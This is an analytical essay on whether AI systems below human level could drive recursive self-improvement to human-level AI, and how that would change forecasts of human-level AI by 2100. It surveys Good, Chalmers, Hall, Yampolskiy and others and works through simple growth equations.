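# Self-improvement from below human level and forecasts of human-level AI before 2100

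## Human-level AI, self-improvement and what "below human level" means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Scientists have been guessing at its arrival date since the 1950s. In many forecasts, human researchers build it, and only then does it start to improve itself or design better successors. But a system still weaker than humans might do a good part of the research that brings AI up to human level, alone or alongside human researchers.

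That possibility raises the questions of whether a forecast of human-level AI may count a system that reached human level by upgrading itself, and how much counting such systems changes the probability that human-level AI exists by 2050 or by 2100. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human researchers working without AI help have a 50% chance of building human-level AI before 2100. She also thinks that AI systems might take over much of the research around 2060, while they are still worse than people at most other things. Then 50% is almost certainly too low as her probability that human-level AI will exist by 2100, though it may still be right for the narrower event in which people do all the work themselves. A published forecast is hard to use if it doesn't specify which of these events it covers.

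### The basic terms

Human-level AI is defined by what a system can do, regardless of how it came into being. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls far short of the definition, and so does a system that writes software and reads X-rays as well as professionals do but cannot plan a year-long project. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on AI timelines in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, took a similar view for a practical reason: what machines can do matters more than how they do it when weighing risks and benefits.

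AI research ability is how well a system designs, trains and tests AI systems. It is narrower than general ability, so a system could be strong at AI research and poor at law or teaching.

Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, including building successors, so that each gain helps to produce the next. If an AI system finds a chip layout that makes the next model cheaper to train, AI has improved AI, but the process is recursive only if the next model is better at finding further improvements. Self-improvement is unaided when humans contribute no research work after the start, though they may still supply electricity and chips. An example would be a system that rewrites its own learning procedure for a year after its makers switch it on and leave. In assisted self-improvement, AI and human researchers share the work. For example, a model writes code and runs experiments for its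 successor while the staff choose the questions and judge the results. AI companies in 2026 increasingly work in roughly this way.

Two routes to human-level AI follow from this. On the direct route, human researchers reach it with no significant research contribution from AI. On the self-improvement route, AI systems produce a significant part of the final gains. The boundary between the routes is blurry because "significant" is imprecise and programmers have long used software to write software.

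A timing distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to human-level AI arriving by each date, including the chance that it never arrives. For example, a forecaster might give 10% by 2035, 50% by 2060, 75% by 2100 and 90% eventually. These probabilities are cumulative, so each is the chance that human-level AI has arrived by then. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is 2060 here. The late tail is the probability on distant dates. With 2100 as the dividing line, the late tail in this example is 25%, made up of 15% for arrival after 2100 and 10% for never.

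The years forecasters give for a 90% probability of human-level AI can be much later than those they give for 50%. Muehlhauser reports a survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of a machine that could carry out most human professions. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The mean answers were 2034, 2072 and 2168, because some respondents named very distant years. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval ran from about 10 to 120 years, or 2026 to 2136, and he called even that unstable.

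Faster research moves probability from later dates to earlier ones, but this raises the forecast for human-level AI by 2100 only if some of that probability moves from after 2100 to before it. If ten percentage points move from 2060 to 2050, the forecast for 2050 rises but the forecast for 2100 stays the same, because it already included those ten points.

### Where the question comes from

The statistician I. J. Good wrote several times between 1951 and 1965 about machines that design machines, and the level of ability at which he had them start varied. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it could do its own programming.

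In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) said that once people have a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He did not specify how capable that first machine must be. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size", so he expected only a short period between having no very good machine and having a great many. He thought a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not arrive within a century, and estimated that, if it did, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5.

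Three years later, Good (1962) described people building the less intelligent machines themselves. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a "baby Newton" for a little more. Only then would they teach the machine about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

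The famous version starts at an even higher level. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. The argument doesn't cover how AI reaches human level, because the explosion begins well above it.

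But the premise is stronger than the argument needs, because the skill that drives the explosion is machine design. A machine that excelled at this but could not follow a novel would be enough, though it would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense or even at human level. In a 2009 conversation later quoted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected people to build an AI smart enough to improve itself within one to ten decades, and its intelligence to rise sharply after that. He did not say that the AI must first reach human level, and his older term "seed AI" covers designs that may start below it.

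Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, returned to the two-stage order. They first argued that people may well create human-level AI before 2100. They then discussed an intelligence explosion, a chain of events leading fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. In their account, a system better than humans at AI design sets off the explosion. In the first stage, they listed developments that might speed up AI. The list does not include AI doing AI research, although their summary mentions "automated science".

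The gap matters because they describe the trigger as an AI better than humans at AI design, and such a system need not be at human level in everything else. If it came before human-level AI, their second stage could begin before the first was complete and could bring about human-level AI. That would be an extra reason to expect human-level AI before 2100, but their argument for the first stage doesn't depend on it.

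Anna Salamon had already helped make The Uncertain Future, a forecasting tool that came closer to including the effect. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented this web application, in which users enter probability distributions for separate factors, such as how long computing power will keep getting cheaper, and see what these imply about when AI will arrive. Its makers preferred distributions to single dates partly because many users found that the scenario they thought of as their main one had less than half of their total probability.

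The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* sets out four questions that users of the tool answer: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if "brain-boosting methods" for humans speed it up. The Uncertain Future's *Question 9* deals with one such method, embryo selection, and mentions drugs, brain-training games and brain-computer interfaces as others.

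The mechanics are worth a look, because they carry over to AI help almost unchanged. The Uncertain Future's *A9 Math* measures progress in "research years", the amount of research that the ordinary scientific workforce does in one year. The model assumes a base of 100,000 researchers. It adds the scientists who result from embryo selection, counting none under the age of 20, and weights each by how many ordinary scientists he or she could replace. It then multiplies the total by a factor for all other kinds of enhancement. With M for that factor, B for the number of selected researchers conceived in a given year and E for their effectiveness, the research years R that pass in calendar year t are

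R(t) = M(t) × [100,000 + Σ B(t − N) × E(t − N)] / 100,000

where the sum runs over every age N from 20 up. Suppose 5,000 selected researchers are at work, each worth five ordinary ones, and other methods make everybody 20% more effective. Then R is 1.2 × 125,000 / 100,000, or 1.5 research years in one calendar year. The site's own illustration is simpler. If AI would have arrived in 2060, and smarter scientists have produced ten extra years' worth of progress by 2050, then AI arrives in 2050.

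The same calculation applies to assisted self-improvement, with AI systems in place of the enhanced scientists. R is then the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than with human researchers alone. The distance still to cover is the human-only work remaining, which is the number of years human researchers without AI help would still need to reach human-level AI. In The Uncertain Future, the speed-up depends on when enhancement technologies arrive and how well they work, not on progress in AI. With AI doing the research, the speed-up would depend on how good AI had already become, which would make the process recursive.

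The tool's makers describe no such term. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists among the model's possible inaccuracies that intelligence enhancement speeds up AI research but not further intelligence enhancement, so the model has no feedback loop for human enhancement either. According to the same page, a run of the model ends when it reaches a catastrophe, human-level AI or the year 2070. The page mentions Good's intelligence explosion as a reason why human-level AI would transform the world, which places the explosion after the end of the run.

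Any speed-up is also limited by the probability that human-level AI is possible at all. Users enter this probability, and The Uncertain Future's *A5 Math* treats it as a chance event decided before the forecast starts. If a user enters 90%, the cumulative probability never exceeds 90%, however fast research goes. Self-improvement can only help in the worlds where human-level AI is possible but people working without AI's help would build it slowly or never.

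### Three meanings of "below human level"

"Below human level" covers at least three situations, and the prospects for self-improvement are quite different in each.

A system may be weaker than people in every skill. Good's lizard machine is the extreme case. He describes it as totally unable to play draughts, let alone design its successor, and in his story people do all the work of improving it. A milder case is a system that writes worse code than a junior programmer, plans worse experiments and misreads the results more often. One copy of it, running at human speed, can take over some laboratory chores and save the staff some hours. Assisted self-improvement can therefore begin here, but people still make nearly all the gains, and the result looks much like the direct route. Unaided self-improvement seems hardest from this starting point, because the system has to find improvements without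 being good at any part of finding them.

A different system may equal people in AI research but trail them in other skills. It might design, train and test models as well as a professional researcher does, but be unable to run a negotiation, teach a class or keep track of a legal dispute over several months. This system is below human level, since negotiating and teaching are cognitive work too. Yet it has the ability that Good's argument relies on, and it could start building a successor that negotiates and teaches. Its success would depend partly on whether the missing skills require better AI research or something else. If they require years of data from real classrooms and courts, the system may have to wait for that data, however good its research is.

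The Uncertain Future might already count this system as human-level. Its definition requires AI that is broadly equivalent to humans in solving problems and achieving goals, but allows it to fall short in particular domains, such as whimsy and personal charisma. On that reading, the run stops just when the system could start to close its remaining gaps. On the stricter definition, which requires matching humans in virtually all domains, the same system is still below human level, at a late step on the self-improvement route. Part of any disagreement about whether AI can raise itself from below human level may come only from this difference in definitions.

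Finally, many fast copies of a system may be strong together even if each copy is weaker than a person. Suppose one copy does 2% as much useful work per hour of thinking as a human researcher, but thinks five times as fast. It then does a tenth of a researcher's work, and a million copies do the work of 100,000 researchers, the size of the whole base workforce in The Uncertain Future. Making the copies is relatively easy. The tool's makers point out that AI minds could be copied with all their past learning intact, though they discuss this only for the world after human-level AI.

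The weak step is adding the copies' work together. The Uncertain Future makes the same assumption about people, treating a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand researchers working for a thousand years. Some research adds up this way, especially where the work splits into small pieces and an easy test can identify the successful attempts. But where the next step needs an idea that no copy can come up with, a million copies may do no better than one. A figure such as "2% of a researcher" can therefore mislead, because it could describe either a slow worker who eventually finishes every task or one who finishes the easiest 2% of tasks and fails at the rest. Greater numbers and speed make up the difference only for the slow worker.

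### Why the order of skills matters

A threshold that covers nearly all skills depends on the ones machines are slowest to acquire. Muehlhauser made this point in his 2016 review, using a concrete version of the threshold that requires a machine to perform at least as well as the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. He remarked that, whatever the exact percentage, the machine will probably be vastly better than humans at many or most other occupations by the time it matches them in the last one. A system just short of human level in this sense is therefore likely to be far above people in most respects and below them in a few.

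He concluded that AI may seem to "woosh" past milestones of this kind unless the skills most relevant to self-improvement are the last to reach human level, and he thought a fast takeoff was possible even then. He was concerned with what happens around and after the threshold, but whether those skills come last matters just as much for when AI reaches it.

Suppose that human researchers working alone would bring the last skill up to human level in 2060, and that AI matches them in AI research in 2045. From then on, AI systems share the work and the progress multiplier is 3. The remaining 15 years of human-only work take 5, and human-level AI arrives in 2050. If AI instead matches human researchers only in 2058, the remaining two years of work take eight months, and human-level AI arrives a little over a year earlier than it would have without AI's help. If AI research is the last skill to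 reach human level, human-level help comes too late to change the date, although weaker help before then might still have brought it forward. Self-improvement would then begin after the forecast event, as in Good's account.

So a forecaster needs a view on where AI research falls in the order. It may come early because much of it happens on computers, where programs run or fail and experiments return scores, so a learning system gets plenty of feedback. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has superhuman coding arrive first, then superhuman AI research, and then AI that beats people at everything. But research may depend so much on planning, judgement and choosing good questions that a system able to do all of it can already do nearly everything else. Or coding could come early and judgement late, in which case human researchers would supply the judgement for some years and the multiplier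 would rise in steps.

People also disagree about how much faster progress would become. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, saw reasons to think that automating AI research would speed progress enough to transform the economy, but noted that others doubt effects of that size. To find out where people disagree, it worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records.

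## Could a weaker system make a stronger one? The argument and its objections

A system below human level can bring human-level AI closer only if it can help make something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this possibility at the end of his case for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (his definition of human level), then AI more intelligent than any human, and finally AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Recursive self-improvement enters only at the last step, so his main argument starts above human level, as Good's did in 1965. Chalmers thought human-level AI before 2100 was more likely than not, and he listed brain emulation (a close simulation of a brain's internal processes), artificial evolution, direct programming and machine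 learning as routes to it.

He then added that the recursive path need not start at human level. A system of far lower overall intelligence would do if it could design a significantly better one, which could do the same in turn. Humans are the clearest example of something that might amplify intelligence in this way, and he found it "not obvious" that anything less intelligent could. He offered little evidence that a lower starting point would work.

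Spelled out, the argument for a lower starting point has four premises:

1. A system below human level can make some improvement to AI systems.
2. The improved system is better at making the next improvement.
3. The gains do not run out before human level.
4. Nothing outside the system, such as a shortage of data, experiments or hardware, stops the process first.

If all four hold, a system below human level leads to one at human level. This could take a week or a thousand years, depending on how strong the feedback is.

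### Can a weaker system improve AI at all?

Alan Turing gave an early reason to start with a machine below adult human level. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall recounts Turing's 1950 estimate that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write an adult mind by hand if they wasted nothing. Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and so would be easy to program. Hall estimated that raising such a machine would take less than 1% of the labour of programming the adult directly.

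Turing's child machine starts below adult human level and reaches it by learning with a human teacher's help, without redesigning anything. His proposal therefore supports the idea that people can build less and let the machine learn the rest, but it isn't an example of a weak system designing a stronger one.

Yudkowsky's seed AI is meant to start weak and make itself stronger, but descriptions differ on how weak it can be. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that probably begins with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code without human intervention until it reasons at human level or above. *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 definition, which covers any AI designed to understand its own workings, change them and keep improving recursively. Yudkowsky denied that this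 was a way to bootstrap from an unintelligent core. He expected benefits only once the system had some intelligence to work with, and true recursive self-improvement only once it had significant general intelligence. He therefore accepted a minimum starting level, though the definition doesn't specify how far below human level it is.

John von Neumann had proposed a minimum of this kind for machines that build other machines, a "critical size" of complexity (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Below this size, each machine builds something simpler than itself, while above it the process can become explosive, with each machine producing others that are more complex and more capable. His claim gives no reason to put the critical size at human level. It could be far higher, or far lower, in which case existing software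 may already exceed it.

Hall's evidence for a high minimum comes from animals. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes a similar point about squirrels, which cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. Any system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. Yampolskiy also cites a 2008 paper by Hall for the stronger claim that starting self-improvement takes "hyperhuman" ability. This would be a Catch-22, since nobody could build the first self-improving system without already having one.

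People with merely human ability improve AI systems all the time, which is a problem for the Catch-22. More than human ability might be necessary for one machine to keep improving itself without limit, but it can't be necessary for making an improvement. The squirrel argument also assumes that an improver must understand all of what it improves. A programmer can speed up one part of a large program without understanding the rest, and a search that tries many variants and keeps the best may need very little understanding. Chalmers made this point about human designers in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to critics, where he argued that evolution and machine learning can produce abilities that nobody could have written down from a complete theory of the mind.

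Chimpanzees are also a poor stand-in for the system that matters most here, because they cannot program at all, while an AI system below human level may program well.

Yampolskiy offers a logical proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its way of solving it, so it could solve the problem all along. Therefore, no program can make itself more capable. But the proof works only if "capable" covers everything a program would eventually do after any amount of rewriting. By that definition, a newborn who will later learn calculus can already do it. Forecasts are about what systems can do by a certain date, and the proof does not rule out improvement in that.

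Some people hold Yudkowsky's early predictions against the whole idea. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021, partly by extrapolating hardware trends. Yudkowsky later marked that article obsolete. In 2001 he guessed that a seed AI would take off around 2008 to 2010. Neither happened, which is evidence against his judgement of dates and against the view that the methods of the time were nearly good enough. The failures are mainly evidence about how hard it is to build a system good enough to start improving itself. They are much weaker evidence about what such a system would do, because nobody had built one. Yampolskiy, writing in 2015, knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

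### Does each gain help with the next?

One improvement by a weak system is worth little if the improved system is no better at AI research. The argument therefore assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He also gave a version that avoids the word "intelligence" and suits systems with uneven skills.

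Let G(x) be how much of some ability a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could create. The ability is self-amplifying, starting from x, if

G′(x) > G(x)

and if, for any two systems a and b in the line of descent with G(a) > G(b),

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

The first condition is that x can create something better than itself. The second is that a system 10% better than another can create things at least 10% better than the other can. Suppose x builds a successor δ times as good as itself. The best system this successor can build is at least δ times as good as the best x could build, and so at least δ times as good as the successor itself. After n generations, ability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

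Chalmers took human beings as the starting point x, but the derivation works for any x that meets the conditions. Let G be AI research ability, and let the first system have half the ability of a human researcher. If each system can build a successor 10% better than itself, the eighth successor passes the human researcher, since 0.5 × 1.1⁸ is about 1.07.

This doesn't account for the other skills that human-level AI needs. Chalmers required only that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in the ability one cares about, or in the capacity to create systems that have it. So the system doesn't need to acquire the missing skills itself if it can build a successor that has them.

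Anna Salamon (2011) argued that this might be easier for software than for people, because developers can copy an AI onto whatever hardware is available, and can edit and test variants of it quickly and precisely. She thought a feedback loop might begin once an AI is better at AI design than the team that brought it to that point. That is a high bar, but it applies only to AI design.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that the feedback should begin earlier and more gradually, because an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should come before one that is great at it. AI would then probably contribute to AI research before it reaches human level. The argument doesn't show that mediocre self-improvers can reach human level by themselves, since they might need ten years for a gain that people make in one.

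Whether a gain carries over to the next round depends on the kind of gain. In Interconnects, Lambert accepts that AI agents will be useful for narrow jobs such as lowering a model's test loss, its error on material held back from training. But a model with a lower test loss isn't necessarily more useful, and it is even less certain to be better at designing experiments. He thinks agents will do well at optimising one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He saw something similar during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, when automated searches for better model designs caused great excitement but never changed his job.

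Yampolskiy raises a related difficulty, which is that a change usually makes a system better at some things and worse at others. If one version is better at chess and the next is better at poker, it's hard to say whether the system has improved. A self-improving system would also have to test for abilities above its own level, which he regards as an unsolved problem. Testing a system below human level is easier when people do it, because they can recognise work that the system could not have produced. A system testing itself can use only tests it can score, such as whether a program runs faster.

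The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar worry in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He imagined a firm called UberTool whose tools were so good at improving one another that it planned to keep the process in-house until it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Ordinary firms use tools to make better tools without taking over the world. If mutual improvement among tools were enough, the explosion should have started long ago, from a level far below human intelligence.

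Yudkowsky's answer depends on what gets improved. In a 2008 post that Lambert quotes, he reserved the word "recursion" for an AI that redesigns its own cognitive algorithms. A better lathe helps a toolmaker but doesn't change the toolmaker's brain. Yudkowsky (2002), in a mailing-list message on milestones for seed AI, had already called the accumulation of human culture "weak" self-improvement, because the store of knowledge grows while the human brain, which improves it from outside, stays equally powerful. He concluded that it isn't safe to assume that a self-enhancing intelligence will grow even exponentially in its early stages, or only exponentially later. By his account, a system that starts well below human level might therefore improve slowly for a long time.

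Chalmers describes a teacher at Berkeley who tested the proportionality thesis with a parody. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the brain's capacity limits how far the process can go. AI design may differ because designers can change the capacity of the system itself, but the parody shows that the argument's form does not guarantee its conclusion.

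Chalmers's evidence for the argument is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Turing helped to give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This gives some support to the idea that systems near the top of the human range could design better ones, but less to the idea that weaker systems could, because it also suggests that a researcher somewhat below the required level produces almost nothing.

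### Do the gains run out before human level?

There can't be a general ceiling on intelligence below human level, since people exist, but a particular process of improvement can stall below it. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which a first gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over endless rounds, these gains compound to only about 21%. A system that starts at 90% of human research ability would pass human level within two rounds, but one that starts at 50% would never get beyond about 61%. The lower the starting level, the more the argument depends on gains not shrinking too quickly.

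Yampolskiy describes a case where self-improvement would soon stop. A supercompiler is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied to its own source code, it might speed itself up by 20% the first time, by 3% the second, and soon not at all. It satisfies the first premise, and briefly the second, but then runs out of improvements of the same kind.

By the time Hall wrote, researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the expectation that self-improvement would continue indefinitely. They had spent decades trying to make learning programs improve themselves, but the programs repeatedly stopped improving. One explanation, according to Hall, lies in inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to choose among the many patterns that would fit its data. Strong assumptions make learning fast but confine it to a narrow area, while weak ones leave too many possibilities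 to search.

Hall concluded that there is a level of ability, which he called "universality", at which a program can improve itself without limit, and that the scientific community has reached it. An individual scientist can get stuck with the wrong assumptions, but a community includes people with different ones, and in time some of them find an approach that works. He suspected that the average human mind falls just short of universality, so he thought AI systems would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before unlimited feedback could begin.

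If Hall is right, no system below the level of a research scientist can keep improving itself forever. But a system needs only limited improvement to reach human level. One that started at half of human research ability, tripled it, and then stopped improving for good would not be universal in Hall's sense, but it would end up at one and a half times human ability. Hall's threshold therefore mostly concerns what happens after human level. The case against starting below human level has to rest on the record of weak systems stalling, which is real evidence but comes from particular programs.

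Hall also expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. That order now looks wrong. In 2026 Lambert described engineering work as already becoming automated, with basic model research next. If AI research ability comes early, a system can reach Hall's research-scientist level while still below human level at other things. Self-improvement could then contribute a lot even if Hall's threshold is right.

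The most familiar reason to think that gains need not run out is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without having any intelligence itself. Hall notes that evolution has the same problem as a learning program, because every structure it builds increases the number of possible next structures. One might therefore expect it to have stopped at single cells. Since it didn't, something about evolution keeps the search manageable, and software might be able to use the same method.

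Biological evolution shows that a process with no understanding can reach human level, but not that it can do so quickly, since it took hundreds of millions of years. It is also, in Yudkowsky's terms, an outside improver, because ancestral apes did not design their descendants. Chalmers likewise counts evolution only as an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones.

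Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom add that evolution's success on Earth may be weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve intelligence, because anyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Chalmers replies that signs of intelligence in separate lineages, such as the octopus, are evidence that it evolves fairly easily. Still, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested his case mainly on brain emulation, which supports the possibility of human-level AI but not the claim that weaker systems can improve themselves to that level.

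Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, used the theory of computation to object to Chalmers's argument. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are fast to check but no method that is fast at solving every case. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. McDermott argued that if P ≠ NP, AI has no "extendible method", which is Chalmers's term for a method that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. In McDermott's formal version of such a method, each round of improvement has to yield a program that quickly solves all NP-complete problems of some type up to a larger size.

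Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that P probably does not equal NP, but answer that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. A system that starts below human level needs even less to match humans. Humans have no fast general method for solving NP-complete problems, so the system doesn't need one either.

McDermott also pointed out that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out such a series. This is correct, but the disagreement then becomes whether gains of that size will continue. Chalmers agrees that this question is difficult and says the success of his argument may depend largely on it.

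Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argued against the singularity hypothesis in 2024. As he states it, the hypothesis is that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at a rapidly accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. He may well be right that such growth would not last, but that would not settle whether self-improvement could bring a system to human level. If growth slowed after a doubling, the singularity hypothesis would be false, but a system that started at 60% of human research ability would still have passed 100%. A system that started at 10% would have reached only 20%.

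Lambert also expects diminishing returns. He cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. More specifically, Lambert worries that AI will make the industry much better at refining known methods but will not supply the new ideas needed for a different kind of AI, such as one that keeps learning after its release. If human-level AI depends on one of those ideas, a system could keep getting better at refinement without ever reaching human level.

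Chalmers's answer to this sort of obstacle is that designers don't have to improve a design step by step. They can also see a promising region of possible designs some distance away and go straight there. Good designers may be able to do this, but a weaker system may be unable to see the promising region. For a system on its own, the objection therefore seems to me stronger than the reply.

### Can something outside the system stop it first?

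Even a system that never runs out of ideas needs information to learn from and hardware to run on. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that if a self-improving program gets no outside input, the algorithmic complexity of its nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could produce it. Roughly, the result holds because anyone who has the first version and the number n can regenerate the nth version by running the process, and writing down n takes few digits. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

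The limit does not apply to a system that reads, measures and runs experiments, because it keeps taking in new information. Even a system that takes in nothing new can become more skilful by working out the consequences of what it already knows, as a chess player does by studying positions alone. But it cannot discover facts about the world that its makers never gave it, and human-level AI needs many such facts.

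Gathering information takes time. Hall observes that people need about a decade to become expert in a field, a scientific community needs longer to develop a theory, and engineers then need years to turn the theory into working software. Faster thinking would shorten some of this work, but not an experiment that has to run for a month.

Lambert's essay is largely about obstacles of this sort. He says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, larger gains in each round than in the last, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four AI agents at once, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so adding more of them helps less and less. People also decide who gets the computing power, and Lambert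 doubts that a company would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working entirely by themselves.

A system might get around some of these limits by buying improvements. According to Yampolskiy, Hall suggested that an AI would do better to earn money from useful work and buy better hardware or software than to improve itself, since it could not compete with a company like Intel. But if the sellers rely on human researchers, the system is improving with human help.

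Chalmers put disasters and shortages of resources in one group of obstacles, and unwillingness or active prevention in another. He thought unwillingness and prevention were most likely to stop an intelligence explosion. A law against building more capable AI, for example, would stop human researchers as well as weaker systems that could improve themselves. Such obstacles lower the probability of human-level AI by every route, so they are a poor reason to leave out self-improvement in particular.

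Friction is also a better argument against a sudden takeoff than against eventual success, because steady progress would still reach human level if it continues for long enough. In Interconnects, Lambert predicts progress that looks more linear than exponential, but allows that this could still produce AGI in the colloquial sense of a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. That is a lower standard than human-level performance in virtually all cognitive domains, but it is close enough to be relevant.

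### What unaided and assisted self-improvement each need

Unaided self-improvement needs all four premises to hold at every level between the system's starting point and human level. At each level, the system must find the next improvement, recognise it as one, and obtain the data and hardware it requires. A single missing idea can end the process. The arguments of von Neumann and Hall, the stalled learning programs and Lambert's doubts about new ideas are all serious objections to unaided self-improvement, especially for a system that starts out weak at AI research.

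Assisted self-improvement strictly needs only a modest form of the first premise, that a system below human level can do some useful research work. People can make the improvements that the AI can't, choose the tests, and restart progress when it stalls. Yampolskiy calls this kind of teamwork "indirect" recursive improvement. He hesitates to call the present version self-improvement, because the human scientists involved do not get better themselves.

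Suppose human researchers alone would need 30 years to reach human-level AI, and AI systems double the pace of research for ten years' worth of that work but don't help with the rest. Those ten years of work take five, so human-level AI arrives after 25 years. The second and third premises both fail in this case, because the gains don't compound and they run out early, but human-level AI still arrives five years sooner. Outside limits also matter less, since people can collect data, build chips and pay for experiments, though they can't always make the experiments run faster.

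The argument is weaker without these premises. If gains don't compound, AI help saves a fixed amount of time, which makes it hard to justify changing a forecast by much. Assisted self-improvement also requires that people can take the steps AI can't. If neither can come up with some necessary idea, AI help only gets them to that obstacle sooner. But a forecaster who thinks no machine below human level could reach it alone still has to estimate how much of the researchers' work such machines could do, and how long that work would take without them.

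## When the feedback is strong enough to reach human level

Whether AI below human level can bring about human-level AI, and how soon, depends on how much each gain speeds up the next. A short equation for this is too simple to produce a forecast, but it shows how strong the feedback has to be. The feedback can be weaker than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests.

### The growth equation

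Let A stand for AI research ability, and suppose that its rate of growth depends only on its current level. Suppose also that doubling A always multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor, whatever the starting level, and that the same holds for tripling it and so on. The relationship must then be a power law:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the gain in ability per year and k sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent, p, measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^p, so progress becomes 41% faster if p is 0.5, twice as fast if p is 1, and almost three times as fast if p is 1.5.

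Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how growth depends on p. If p is below 0, progress keeps slowing down. If p is 0, ability rises in a straight line. Between 0 and 1, it rises faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, and at exactly 1 it grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and in the equation ability reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before that date.

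Human level, however, is a finite distance away. A small gain dA takes dA/(kA^p) years, and adding up all the small gains between a starting level A₀ and human level H gives the total time:

t = (H^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p)) / (k(1 − p)) if p is not 1

t = ln(H/A₀) / k if p is 1

This time is finite for every value of p, so ability eventually reaches human level with or without an explosion, as long as nothing halts progress on the way. A forecast has to estimate whether this happens by 2100.

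Suppose ability is 1 in 2026, human level is 100, and k is 0.2 a year. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how far away human level is on such a scale.

| Feedback exponent p | Years to human level | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 | 2035 |
| 1 | 23 | 2049 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 2116 |
| 0 | 495 | 2521 |

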